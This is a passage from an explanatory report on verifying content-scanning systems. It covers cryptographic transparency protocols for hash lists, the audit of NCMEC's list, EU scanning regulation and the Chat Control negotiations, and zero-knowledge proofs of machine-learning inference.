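| Proof of absence | The operator convinces someone who asks about a lawful picture | The entries on the list | 3, for that picture only |
| Delayed notice | The system informs a user whose content matched | The list and, for a time, the match | 3, after the fact |

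None of the three supports the fourth claim, that nothing else runs, because each concerns only the declared list.

### Certification by outside groups

Users would have had to take Apple's or its auditor's word that Apple had followed its two-jurisdiction rule. With the Princeton protocol, the organisations vouch for the list themselves using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

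According to *SoK*, the protocol uses threshold signatures, which a group can produce only if enough of its members take part. Suppose three organisations, A, B and C, agree that any two of them can approve a list. Their joint signing key is 10, but none of them holds it. Each holds a share, which is the value of 10 + 3x at x = 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so A has 13, B has 16 and C has 19. If the list reduces to the number 20, an organisation approves it by multiplying 20 by its share and publishing the result.

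| Who approves | Their results | How the results combine | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 260 and 320 | 2 × 260 − 320 | 200 |
| A and C | 260 and 380 | (3 × 260 − 380) ÷ 2 | 200 |
| B and C | 320 and 380 | 3 × 320 − 2 × 380 | 200 |

Any two organisations together get 200, the same signature that the full key would have produced (10 × 20). One organisation alone cannot compute it, because many different lines pass through a single point. With numbers this small, anyone could divide 200 by 20 to recover the key, but real systems prevent this by using elliptic curves, as Apple's protocol does. The Princeton code repository, citp's *public-verification* (2021), lists BLS signatures among its topics. These are elliptic-curve signatures that combine in this way.

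The public sees one short signature, which shows that enough organisations approved this exact list without revealing any of the hashes. If the operator later adds an entry, the signature is no longer valid for the list, so certification also partly supports the claim that the list is fixed. It does not show that everyone has the same list, because the organisations will sign many versions over the years and an operator could send one user an old version with a valid signature. Users would still need to compare root hashes to detect this.

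The organisations' approval of the original hashes is worth little unless somebody also checks that Apple's blinded table contains those hashes and no others.

In the example, the signature is the same whichever two organisations sign, so a user cannot tell which ones approved the list. She might want to know, because two friendly governments could submit a list together. Separate signatures from named organisations would show her, though they would take a little more data. A low threshold would let a few compromised organisations approve a bad entry, but a high one would let a few slow or reluctant organisations delay the addition of new abuse images.

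Certifiers can also be wrong. Teague and Cohney cite a report that in 2020 more than 10% of the images Irish police received from NCMEC were not child abuse material. Hash lists may well be more accurate than these referrals, but the figure shows that a trusted source can make many mistakes. Requiring two approvals helps only if both organisations look at the image, rather than one adopting the other's hashes.

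Coercion is harder to deal with. Teague and Cohney suggest that Australian police might deliberately add images that are illegal to possess but unrelated to child abuse, such as a whistleblower's evidence of war crimes. The police signature would be genuine, but the list would still break the declared policy.

### Proving that a news photo is not a target

The war-crimes example is based on a real case. Australia's national broadcaster, the ABC, published allegations about the conduct of Australian forces in Afghanistan, based on leaked material that included images. Federal police later raided the ABC to try to identify the source. Teague and Cohney ask whether anyone could detect such images being added to a list of illegal hashes.

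Suppose a broadcaster has published one of these photos and wants assurance that a monitor is not scanning for it. The operator cannot show the broadcaster the list, and the broadcaster would have little reason to trust a bare denial. In Apple's design, a photo's hash determines the only position in the table where a matching entry could be, so the operator only needs to prove that this position holds no match.

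In the toy version of Apple's protocol, the operator's secret is 7, and the position in question holds 140. The news photo's hash is 23. If the photo were on the list, the position would hold 7 × 23 = 161. The operator could prove that the photo isn't on the list by revealing the 7, but then anyone could divide 140 by 7 and learn that a picture with the hash 20 is on it.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. A standard way to show that two hidden values differ is to multiply their difference by a secret random number and publish the result.

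| | The news photo | A listed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | 23 | 20 |
| Entry if it were listed (7 × hash) | 161 | 140 |
| Entry actually in the table | 140 | 140 |
| Difference | 21 | 0 |
| Difference × random number (here 4) | 84 | 0 |

The broadcaster sees only the result, 84. A nonzero result means the photo is not the entry at that position, and the random multiplier hides the size of the difference. If the photo is on the list, the result is zero whatever the multiplier. The operator must also prove, again in zero knowledge, that it used its real secret in the calculation, because otherwise it could announce any number.

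Because this check tests the hash itself, it would catch a forced collision that an auditor of the source images would miss. If an altered abuse image on the list had the same hash as the news photo, the operator could not prove that the hash was absent. The check would also expose the photo's hash if a dishonest operator had put it in one of the table's empty positions, provided that the proof covered the same table that phones carry.

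#### What the proof leaves open

The main limitation is that somebody has to think of the right picture to check. Teague and Cohney object that such methods work only "if you know what you're looking for". Civil society groups could reduce the problem by requesting proofs for thousands of well-known protest photographs, flags and leaflets, but they would still miss an obscure picture that mattered to one government.

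Teague and Cohney add that the methods do not solve the problem of whistleblower detection. Before publication, perhaps only the source, a journalist and the government have a leaked picture. To ask whether the monitor checks for it, the source would have to give the operator its hash, and the request could identify her.

The operator also cannot answer every request, because someone with a collection of abuse images could ask about each one and learn from the operator's silence which were on the list. Scheffler and colleagues provide proofs for lawful content only, so someone has to decide which requests qualify. If the operator decides, a refusal might mean that the photo is a target or that the operator distrusts the person asking.

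With perceptual hashes, it is harder to prove that an image is not on the list than in the toy example. Many monitors also accept close matches, and Teague and Cohney consider it hard to prove that a list contains no close hash. A 96-bit hash has 96 neighbours that differ from it in one bit and 147,536 that differ in at most three, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. Even with exact matching, a cropped copy of the news photo may have a different hash and need its own proof.

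These protocols take the hash function as given. If the function is secret, as PhotoDNA's is, a photo's owner would have to rely on the operator to tell them which hash to check. Jain's scanner used a specially trained function, and it recognised its target from hashes that were close but not identical to a listed one. With such a function, an operator could truthfully prove that the exact hash of a photo was not on the list while the monitor still flagged the photo.

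Finally, each proof applies to only one version of the table. Apple planned to leave a few randomly chosen entries out of every release, so a photo could be absent from one release and present in the next even if the underlying list had not changed.

### Telling people about wrong matches

Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) pointed out that Apple's design gave the phone no indication of whether Apple had flagged its user. A user whose pictures showed abuse would have noticed when Apple disabled her account. But if the reviewers found that all her matches were mistakes, she would not have learned from the protocol that strangers had looked at her photos.

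Scheffler and Mayer found that the technical literature on moderating encrypted content paid very little attention to notice and appeal. Some designs that report matches to a server had no way to ensure that the user learned of a match. A company can promise to notify users, but it could most easily break that promise when it had something to hide. Scheffler and colleagues therefore propose a cryptographic protocol for notification.

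Their paper presents the notice as a remedy for false positives. *SoK* describes it more broadly, as ensuring that everyone whose content matches, truly or falsely, eventually learns that the system revealed it. The notice is delayed because a guilty user who received it immediately could destroy evidence. *SoK* quotes a similar principle from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that access to a phone should be open to audit and "eventually made transparent to the user", with a delay if law enforcement needs secrecy.

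Unlike proofs of absence, notification could reveal targets that nobody had suspected. Suppose a monitor has secretly flagged 500 people who saved an image of the same banned leaflet. If the notices identify the pictures, some of those people may compare notices and find that they all had the leaflet.

The notices would be less informative if the monitor flagged many pictures by mistake. People who had photographed the target of Jain's scanner might each have received a notice, but so would a huge number of people with unrelated pictures, and the pattern would have been hard to see.

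Timing is another weakness. A notice that arrives a year later does not help a dissident whom the police have already arrested, although it may help others establish what happened. Notification also gives abusers a slow way to test the list, by uploading altered images and waiting to see which ones lead to a notice.

A wrongly matched user may also want to appeal. Scheffler and Mayer write that if a reviewer finds a blocked message harmless, the sender should be able to send it promptly, but how to do this is an unsolved technical problem. A list of permitted items could allow it but raises questions of privacy and efficiency. Scheffler and Mayer also encourage research on collecting statistics without exposing individual users, so that the public could check claims such as a service's overall false-positive rate.

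### Costs and related designs

Scheffler and colleagues describe the three protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing private matching systems. Their code is public, so others can run it.

It is fairly clear how two of the protocols scale. A threshold signature like the one in the example stays the same size however many organisations take part. A proof about one position in Apple's table does not have to grow with the list, but the operator would need to produce a new proof for each photo and each release, so thousands of requests from civil society groups would take thousands of times as much work as one.

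The certifiers' time may well be the larger burden. An organisation that spent ten seconds looking at the picture behind each of five million hashes would need nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. Only people with legal permission to see such pictures could do this work.

*Credibility in Private Set Membership* (Garg, Hajiabadi and colleagues, 2023) addresses the opposite lie, a false claim that an item is in the database. Its main example is a service that warns people about leaked passwords. A user's device asks whether her password is in a database of leaks, without revealing the password, and a dishonest service could answer yes to trick her into changing it. The paper's protocol makes it infeasible for a service that does not know the password to convince her that it is in the database.

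People worried about retargeting mostly fear a false no, so this guarantee cannot replace a proof of absence. Some of the paper's other results are more useful for checking a monitor. The exchange takes two messages, and the data sent grows with the logarithm of the database's size. All else being equal, a list of a billion entries would need about one and a half times as much data as a list of a million. Most perceptual hashes require comparisons looser than exact equality, and Garg and colleagues give versions for these too. The most general version relies on fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted.

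*SoK* mentions another design, in which anyone can verify a stated property of a secret list, such as a maximum number of entries. Such a limit would stop an operator from adding a whole archive of political pictures, but it would do little against one who added only a few, since Jain's scanner needed only one doctored entry.

### No known deployment

No service appears to use the Princeton protocols, and Apple never launched the system they were built for. As of January 2025, the code had last been changed on 7 December 2022, the day Apple abandoned its plan. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* cites the protocols as a response to concerns about client-side scanning, but notes that Apple still defended its decision to drop the plan in August 2023.

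Scheffler and Mayer recommend cryptographic transparency for unencrypted services too, where companies already match hashes on their own servers. They are more cautious about encrypted services. In *SoK*, they endorse no particular design and write that systems that would disclose users' encrypted content have not yet been shown to be trustworthy enough to deploy.

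## Audits of hash lists and the European Union's scanning rules

Platforms that match hashes today rely on trusted organisations rather than cryptographic proofs to keep wrong entries off their target lists. NCMEC compiles one of the main lists in the United States, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them taken down, compiles another in Britain. In 2023 an outside company reviewed every picture and video behind NCMEC's own list. European Union law limits what companies may look for in private messages but does not require such an audit.

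### Who compiles the lists and who may look

In *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, the IWF says that it is a charity independent of government and police and that it has itself verified every hash it contributes. It supplies hashes to its member companies directly and also through NCMEC's platform. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, NCMEC hosts several sharing schemes, some for passing hashes from hotlines to platforms and others for passing them between platforms. "NCMEC's hashes" can therefore mean several lists, and different people vouch for each.

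Very few people may lawfully check the images behind a hash list's entries. NCMEC has special permission to hold the images in the United States, and in Britain an agreement between prosecutors and police protects the IWF's analysts. A journalist or academic who opened one would risk prosecution. An auditor therefore needs the list compiler's permission and in practice has to work on its premises.

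### The audit of NCMEC's list

NCMEC asked for bids in April 2023 and chose Concentrix, an outsourcing company that moderates content for large corporations. The audit covered 325,885 videos and 213,037 images, or 538,922 items in all. Concentrix (2024) reported to NCMEC that nine moderators worked at an NCMEC site in Rochester, New York, from 16 October to 8 December 2023. Two of them separately judged whether each item met the definition of child pornography in US federal law.

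They confirmed 99.99% of the items and listed 59 exceptions:

| Reason for the exception | Items |
|---|---|
| Did not meet the federal definition | 50 |
| Cartoon or anime that did not meet the definition | 5 |
| Damaged video that would not play | 2 |
| Impossible to tell whether the person was a child | 2 |

NCMEC told Concentrix that it had removed all 59 within five business days.

Only about one entry in 9,000 failed, which is good evidence that the list was not full of mistakes. It also suggests that the list was far more accurate than the referrals Irish police received from NCMEC in 2020. But the result is weaker evidence against deliberate retargeting, which might need only one entry. Concentrix does not say what the 50 rejected items showed. They may have shown young-looking adults, an understandable error, or something unrelated to abuse.

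The moderators also worked fast. They completed nearly 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks while spending 40% to 65% of their working time looking at content. Assuming a 40-hour week, they had four to six seconds per review, unless their software showed several items at once. That is long enough to notice that a picture shows a political leaflet but too short to watch a video, and three-fifths of the items were videos.

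Concentrix reports that NCMEC did not intervene after the audit began. However, NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* confirms that NCMEC had chosen the auditor and trained the moderators, who used NCMEC's review system, technology and protocols. The moderators therefore saw only what that system showed them. Nothing suggests that NCMEC hid anything, but auditors trying to catch a dishonest list compiler would need their own way to confirm that they had seen the whole list.

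The report describes no check that the hashes on the list came from the files the moderators viewed. An auditor could check this by recomputing each file's hash, which is quick and does not require anyone to view the files. The moderators also did not test which other files the entries would match, so a forced collision would have passed the audit.

In 2013, Ken Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, examined whether the IWF's work complied with human rights law. Such a review can show whether an organisation makes decisions properly, but it does not measure how many entries in its hash list are wrong. Concentrix called its own audit the first of its kind for any list of abuse hashes, which implies that nobody had yet checked the IWF's list in the same way.

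### What a periodic audit misses

The Concentrix audit describes the list as it stood in late 2023. NCMEC has had three years since then to add entries, and auditors would never see an entry added after one audit and removed before the next.

More frequent audits would help, but a full review is expensive and exposes the reviewers to terrible material. Checking a random sample would reduce both problems and is a good way to estimate an error rate, but it is a poor way to find a planted entry. If an auditor draws 5,000 items from a list of 538,922, her chance of including one particular entry is 0.9%. If someone had planted 50 entries, she would still miss all of them 63% of the time. If there were only one, she would have to check 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding it.

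It would be better to audit the whole list once and then review only the additions. The auditor would need to confirm that the old entries had not changed, which a root hash would make possible. Concentrix identified the list it audited only by the number of items and the dates. If it had also published a root hash, a later auditor could have started where Concentrix stopped, and platforms could have shown that they were using the audited version. The certification protocol from Princeton would have let users check the auditor's approval themselves.

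### From the list to the platform

Even a perfect audit of NCMEC's list would leave most of a platform's monitor unexamined. The platform decides which lists to load, how close a match must be, and what happens to the user after a match. It may also add its own entries. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that when Google finds new abuse material, it may create a hash and add it to an internal repository. This is a sensible way to stop a new image from spreading, but Concentrix did not examine that repository.

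The IWF seems to take some interest in what companies do with its hashes, since a page on its website, *Thank you for your help*, acknowledges receipt of a "Hash List Global Deployment Audit" form. If member companies fill in the form themselves, as the name suggests, the IWF learns only what they choose to report. The IWF might catch an outdated copy of the list or a misunderstanding about where to use it, but probably not a company that was hiding a second list.

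An auditor of the platform would need access to the running system to compare the loaded list with the certified ones, account for every extra entry, read the code that handles matches, and trace where the reports go. The right to do this depends on the law, and the EU has the most detailed rules.

### The interim regulation

EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so a company that wants to scan them needs an exception. The previous exception expired on 3 April 2026, a week after Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). Outsiders knew that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat would continue scanning because the companies announced it (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*). Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur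 Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, called the continued scanning illegal.

In July the EU adopted a new exception, Regulation 2026/1881, which applies until 3 April 2028. It permits scanning but does not require it. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) excludes audio and any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".

The regulation allows scanning for the "sole purpose" of detecting child sexual abuse material and the solicitation of children (grooming), reporting both, and removing the material. A company that used the exception to look for leaked documents would be breaking the law. That would give employees a reason to refuse and regulators a reason to act, but only if they found out about it.

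Before using a scanning technology, a company must assess its effects on privacy and consult the data-protection authority. An outside body is most likely to learn how the monitor works during this consultation. Companies that were already scanning may continue for up to eight months without completing it, if they began it within a month. The regulation does not require a new consultation each time the target list changes, and no authority could keep up with daily additions.

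The regulation sets no maximum error rate, but companies must keep errors as low as possible and correct their consequences without delay. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. The regulation requires human oversight in general but does not expressly require this confirmation for matches with known material. If someone added an innocent picture to a list of known material, a match might therefore reach the police without any employee having looked at it.

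Software that scans text must be unable to "deduce the substance of the content" and may only detect patterns that point to abuse. It is hard to see how an outsider could check that a modern language model meets this requirement, since it can recognise grooming largely because it processes what the messages mean.

Each company must publish a yearly report with the volume of data it processed, the number of cases, complaints and their outcomes, the false positives of each technology, and the organisations that received data. The first reports are due from 1 February 2027, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish campaign blog. These figures will help in judging accuracy. They would not reveal secret retargeting, because a company that quietly forwarded copies of a leaflet to a government would not count them as cases or errors.

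If a company removes a user's content, blocks their account or suspends their service, the regulation also requires it to tell them about their right to complain. The company need not notify a user whose picture a reviewer opened and found harmless.

According to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), national data-protection authorities monitor the scanning. The Commission must publish the names of the child-protection organisations that receive reports, and must later evaluate the regulation. Under general data-protection law, the authorities can demand information, enter premises and carry out audits. The regulation does not require them to use these powers, nor does it require companies to hire an independent auditor.

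The introduction to the European Union's scanning rules says the hashes come from a database of "verified" abuse material that a public-interest organisation maintains. No article specifies who must verify the entries or how often. The text also calls a hash a "unique, non-reconvertible digital signature", although researchers have found different images that share a perceptual hash and have partly reconstructed faces from such hashes.

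### The audit duty in the Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require independent audits. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information and details that would create security risks.

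| | Interim regulation | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Messaging and webmail without end-to-end encryption | Very large online platforms and search engines |
| Permitted purpose | Detecting child sexual abuse and grooming | Content moderation, with purposes the company must disclose |
| Errors | As few as possible, with yearly figures | Published indicators of accuracy and possible error rate |
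| Outside check | Supervision by data-protection authorities | Independent audit every year |

The audits required by Article 37 of the Digital Services Act could be a useful check on retargeting. Companies must state the precise purposes of their automated moderation, and an auditor, who would have access that black-box testers lack, can test whether that statement is true. But the audit covers many other duties, from advertising to the protection of minors, and the Act does not specifically require her to look for undeclared targets. She also could not lawfully open the abuse images behind a hash list without special permission.

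The Digital Services Act does not treat private messaging or email as an online platform, because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. Its requirement that large services undergo yearly independent audits can therefore cover public groups and channels, where outsiders can already see a good deal, but not ordinary chats. The EU requires no such audit for the scanning of private messages.

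### What the permanent regulation might add

The Commission proposed a permanent regulation, widely known as Chat Control, in May 2022. Under the original proposal, authorities could order companies to scan everyone's messages, including encrypted ones. A new EU Centre would supply the hashes and other indicators, and companies could use them only to detect child sexual abuse. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have each rejected parts of this plan and have been negotiating with the Commission over a replacement.

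*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wants to let companies search on their own initiative only for known material in the EU Centre's database, and only if they connect to it. An auditor could then examine one list instead of many, and a company's private additions would be unlawful. But a single bad entry would also do more harm, because every connected service would search for it.

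The negotiators have also discussed "search plans", in which a company would apparently set out its technology and its safeguards against errors. If companies had to publish these plans, outsiders would have a more precise declared policy to check. The idea was vague enough that the German government's negotiators did not know what it meant before the talks on 29 September. Those talks settled only the tasks of the EU Centre.

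Alexandersson's post *Chat Control 2* (2026) summarises the Council's note on that meeting. Some governments might accept search plans and a review after the event, but the Council insists that safeguards must not hinder or delay voluntary scanning. A review done only afterwards could still find retargeting if the reviewer could see the logs and old versions of the list.

### Known images, new images and grooming

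The main dispute is about what companies may look for. A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November records the governments' positions. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, sets out these positions alongside those of other groups.

| | Known images | New images | Grooming | Whose messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine governments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any user's |
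| Several others | Yes | Yes | No | Any user's |
| Some others | Yes | No | No | Any user's |
| Parliament | Yes | No | No | Specific users', with a judge's approval |

The choice of scope affects how well anyone can check the monitor. Known images are matched against a list, which someone with legal permission can check entry by entry, as Concentrix did. Detecting new images and grooming requires classifiers, which have no list of targets to inspect. The widest scope would therefore extend scanning to the targets that are hardest to audit.

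Supporters of the wider scope have a serious argument, because a search for known images cannot find uncatalogued abuse. In the cable, Spain's representative mentioned a Spanish organisation that had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. France and Hungary treat grooming as a red line. According to Rudl, the Council also worries that detections would fall if companies could search only individual users.

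Child-protection groups mostly side with these governments or want them to go further. In December 2025, the children's rights network Eurochild quoted a coalition that asked for a permanent legal basis to detect every form of online abuse, including grooming. IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) called for a regulation that enables voluntary detection. Earlier, after Denmark proposed dropping mandatory orders from the Council's version, the IWF had said that voluntary detection alone would not be enough. It regards matching known images as effective and respectful of privacy.

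Parliament's negotiators argue that a law allowing mass surveillance would not survive in court. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, gave this as the reason they are standing firm (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The Council's own lawyers share some of this concern. Meister reports that they objected to a compromise in June because it still involved a general search of private communications, though they saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

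Under Parliament's model, a judge would also see each request before the search begins. The judge could refuse a request that fell outside the law and could later ask what the company had found. But the judge would not see the company's software directly, so it could run a second, undeclared search without the judge's knowledge.

### The scientists' letter

The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reported that 594 scientists and security researchers had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning by 1 December 2026. Alvy's *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (2026) reported that the number had passed 650 by the next day, and described the letter as the fifth such warning since 2023.

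The signatories write that perceptual hashing has proved "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", and that attackers could cause false matches against innocent people. The published attacks on NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and PDQ support this. The signatories also warn that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose millions of people's private data to review.

That warning applies better to classifiers than to the matching of known images. At an error rate of 1%, scanning 100 million innocent pictures would produce a million false alarms. Apple's test of hash matching on 100 million ordinary photos produced three false alarms. Apple used its own hash and chose the photos, so the figure may not apply to other services, but the gap is too large for one error rate to describe both technologies. The reports due in February should give separate figures for each.

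In the letter, the scientists also warn of retargeting: undemocratic governments could use such a system to detect, in real time, memes that criticise them. They support Parliament's position that only the messages of suspects identified by a judicial authority should be analysed. This limit would greatly reduce the number of people a retargeted monitor could reach, though it would not prove what the monitor looks for.

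### The talks in December 2026

By late May the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent regulation. That agreement now looks less secure. A proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, leaked on 1 December. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that it would drop the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that companies might then be able to scan messages on users' devices before encrypting them, the approach Apple abandoned.

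The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a negotiating mandate. Reuter's article that afternoon did not report an outcome and described an agreement at the 8 December talks as far from certain. The proposal under discussion would combine voluntary scanning of all users with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft said that adding one side's demands to the other's was no compromise. If the talks fail, companies can continue scanning unencrypted messages under the interim regulation until April 2028.

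## Zero-knowledge proofs of which classifier ran

An auditor who examined the weights of a classifier for detecting new abuse images or grooming would still not know whether the operator kept using those weights. The operator could show this with zkML, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to tie each result to a machine-learning model that the operator has committed to. Until recently, zkML was far too slow for large models.

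### Twitter's ranking model

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published the source code of its recommendation algorithm. The code did not show how a given tweet would rank, because trained models did the ranking and, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explained, Twitter released neither the models nor the data behind them. Users could read about the system but could not check that Twitter was running it, or that it treated them like everyone else.

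On 17 April Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, announced a proposal for checking Twitter's algorithm with zkML. Fortune (2023) reproduced his post, in which he complained that the weights "remain hidden". Under his proposal, Twitter could keep the weights secret but publish a commitment to them. It could then attach a proof to a tweet's score that the committed model had computed it. If Twitter scored one politician's tweets with a different model, it could not produce valid proofs for those scores.

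A ranking model and a safety classifier both turn content into a score, so the same method could work for a monitor. It would also have the same gap, because every proof about a committed model would still be valid even if the model had learned to push down tweets on some subject. The immediate obstacle was speed. In September 2023, Kang wrote that verifying the Twitter model took six hours, which made the technique "too slow in practice".

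### From weights to proof

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into proofs about training, testing and inference (running a trained model on an input). Verifying a monitor in operation requires proofs of inference.

Take a toy classifier that counts two kinds of word in a message. Its secret weights are 3 and 5, so a message with four words of the first kind and two of the second scores 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22. The secret threshold is 20, so the classifier flags the message. A proof of this verdict takes five steps:

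1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights and the threshold. It mixes in a random number, because otherwise anyone could find such small values by trying them all.
2. It rewrites the classifier as arithmetic constraints, which are equations that use only addition and multiplication.
3. It runs the classifier on the message and records every intermediate value.
4. It computes a proof that it knows secret values which satisfy all the constraints and agree with the commitment.
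5. The user checks the proof against the commitment, her message and the verdict. She does not learn the weights, the threshold or the score.

| Part of the classifier | Constraint | The operator's secret values |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the first kind of word | w₁ × 4 = a | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Weigh the second kind | w₂ × 2 = b | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Add the results | a + b = s | 12 + 10 = 22 |
| Compare with the threshold | s − t = d, and d is not negative | 22 − 20 = 2 |

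The operator could not prove that this message had passed, because the committed values do not produce that verdict. Peng and colleagues note that checking a proof usually takes far less work than producing it, so a user with an ordinary computer can check a calculation that needed a data centre.

A real model has billions of multiplications, and provers save work by checking many of them together. Most are in matrix products, which combine a table of inputs with a table of weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a random number to reduce each product to a single equation. Suppose the inputs have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and computing it directly takes eight multiplications.

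If the random number is 10, combining the entries of the product with powers of 10 gives 19 + 220 + 4,300 + 50,000 = 54,539. Similarly, the columns of the inputs combine to give 301 and 402, and the rows of the weights give 65 and 87. Then 301 × 65 + 402 × 87 is also 54,539. Apart from the powers of 10, this check needs two multiplications instead of eight. For two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 entries, the number of constraints falls from about a billion to about two million.

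The operator must commit to its answer before it learns the random number. If it knew in advance that the number would be 10, it could replace 19 and 22 with 9 and 23 and get the same total. In practice the number comes from a cryptographic hash of what the operator has committed to, so the operator cannot choose it and no outsider needs to be online to supply it.

### Why comparisons and rounding are expensive

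Additions and multiplications take fairly little computation to prove. Comparing a score with a threshold is harder, because the numbers in these proofs wrap around to 0 at a fixed prime. If the prime is 97, subtracting a threshold of 20 from a score of 17 gives 94 instead of −3, so there is no minus sign to show that the score is below the threshold.

The operator must therefore also prove that the difference is a small number. In the toy example, it writes 2 as the binary digits 0010 and proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make 2. This takes five constraints, whereas a multiplication takes one. A message scoring 17 would give a difference of 94, which does not fit into four binary digits, so the operator could not prove that the message was a match.

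Rounding needs similar checks. To prove that 22 ÷ 4 rounds down to 5, the operator shows that 22 = 4 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder, 2, lies between 0 and 3. A model that works in whole numbers has to round constantly to keep its values from quickly becoming too large.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, because smaller numbers make the arithmetic faster. The sums inside a large model can approach or exceed that prime, so the prover also has to prove limits on them. Otherwise, an operator could change the calculation and still produce a proof that passes.

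Functions such as exponentials have no short formula using only additions and multiplications. For these functions, provers use a public table of inputs and correct outputs, and prove that every input-output pair the model used is in the table. Sable's table has about 67 million rows, and a run on 16,384 tokens requires about 700 billion lookups.

Many of those lookups come from softmax, the step that turns a language model's attention scores into proportions. The model computes a score for each pair of tokens, so doubling a message's length roughly quadruples the number of scores. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies similar methods to proofs of training, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for models with one to two billion parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) also identifies attention as what limits how far its method can scale.

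Rounding causes a second difficulty. Commercial services compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the last digits of a result depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the software and the number of requests a server is handling. A proof needs one exact answer, so current provers mostly replace the model with a version that uses integers.

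The replacement reduces accuracy somewhat. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 81.8% on a broad test of knowledge, against 83.2% for the original. On Wikipedia text, the two versions predicted the same next token 86.3% of the time.

An operator can serve the integer version to everyone, as Solberg intends, or keep serving its usual model and use the integer version only for proofs. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to the second option because an honest company cannot prove an answer on which the two versions disagree. In a monitor, they would mostly disagree on content that scored close to the threshold, where users are likely to contest the verdict.

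### What a proof costs

Published proving times have fallen quickly. According to Solberg, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took about 22 seconds on a processor to produce a proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for three sizes of GPT-2 with a different prover. Some researchers now work with far larger models. Wang built a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced the prover FlashProve. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 401 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

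| Model | What was proved | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hardware | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | One inference | 22 s | – | – | CPU | 2025, Qu and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small (0.12 billion parameters) | 16 tokens | 104 s | – | – | 32 CPU threads | 2026, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large (0.77 billion) | 16 tokens | 526 s | – | – | 32 CPU threads | 2026, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
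| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 2026, Solberg |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 2026, Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion) | A 1,024-token passage | About 9 s, averaged over a batch of 24 | 18.8 MB | – | One H100 GPU | 2026, FlashProve figures from Solberg |

The rows are not directly comparable because the GPT-2 tests ran on CPUs and the others on GPUs, and the proofs do not all offer the same protection. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. This leakage is acceptable for an openly published model or an auditor allowed to see the weights, but not for a secret classifier whose proofs go to every user.

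FlashProve keeps the weights hidden but by default proves only one token, the most likely one to follow the passage. This seriously limits its use for a chatbot, which writes long answers, but it might suit a monitor well, because a model can read a message and reply with a single token that means "flag" or "pass".

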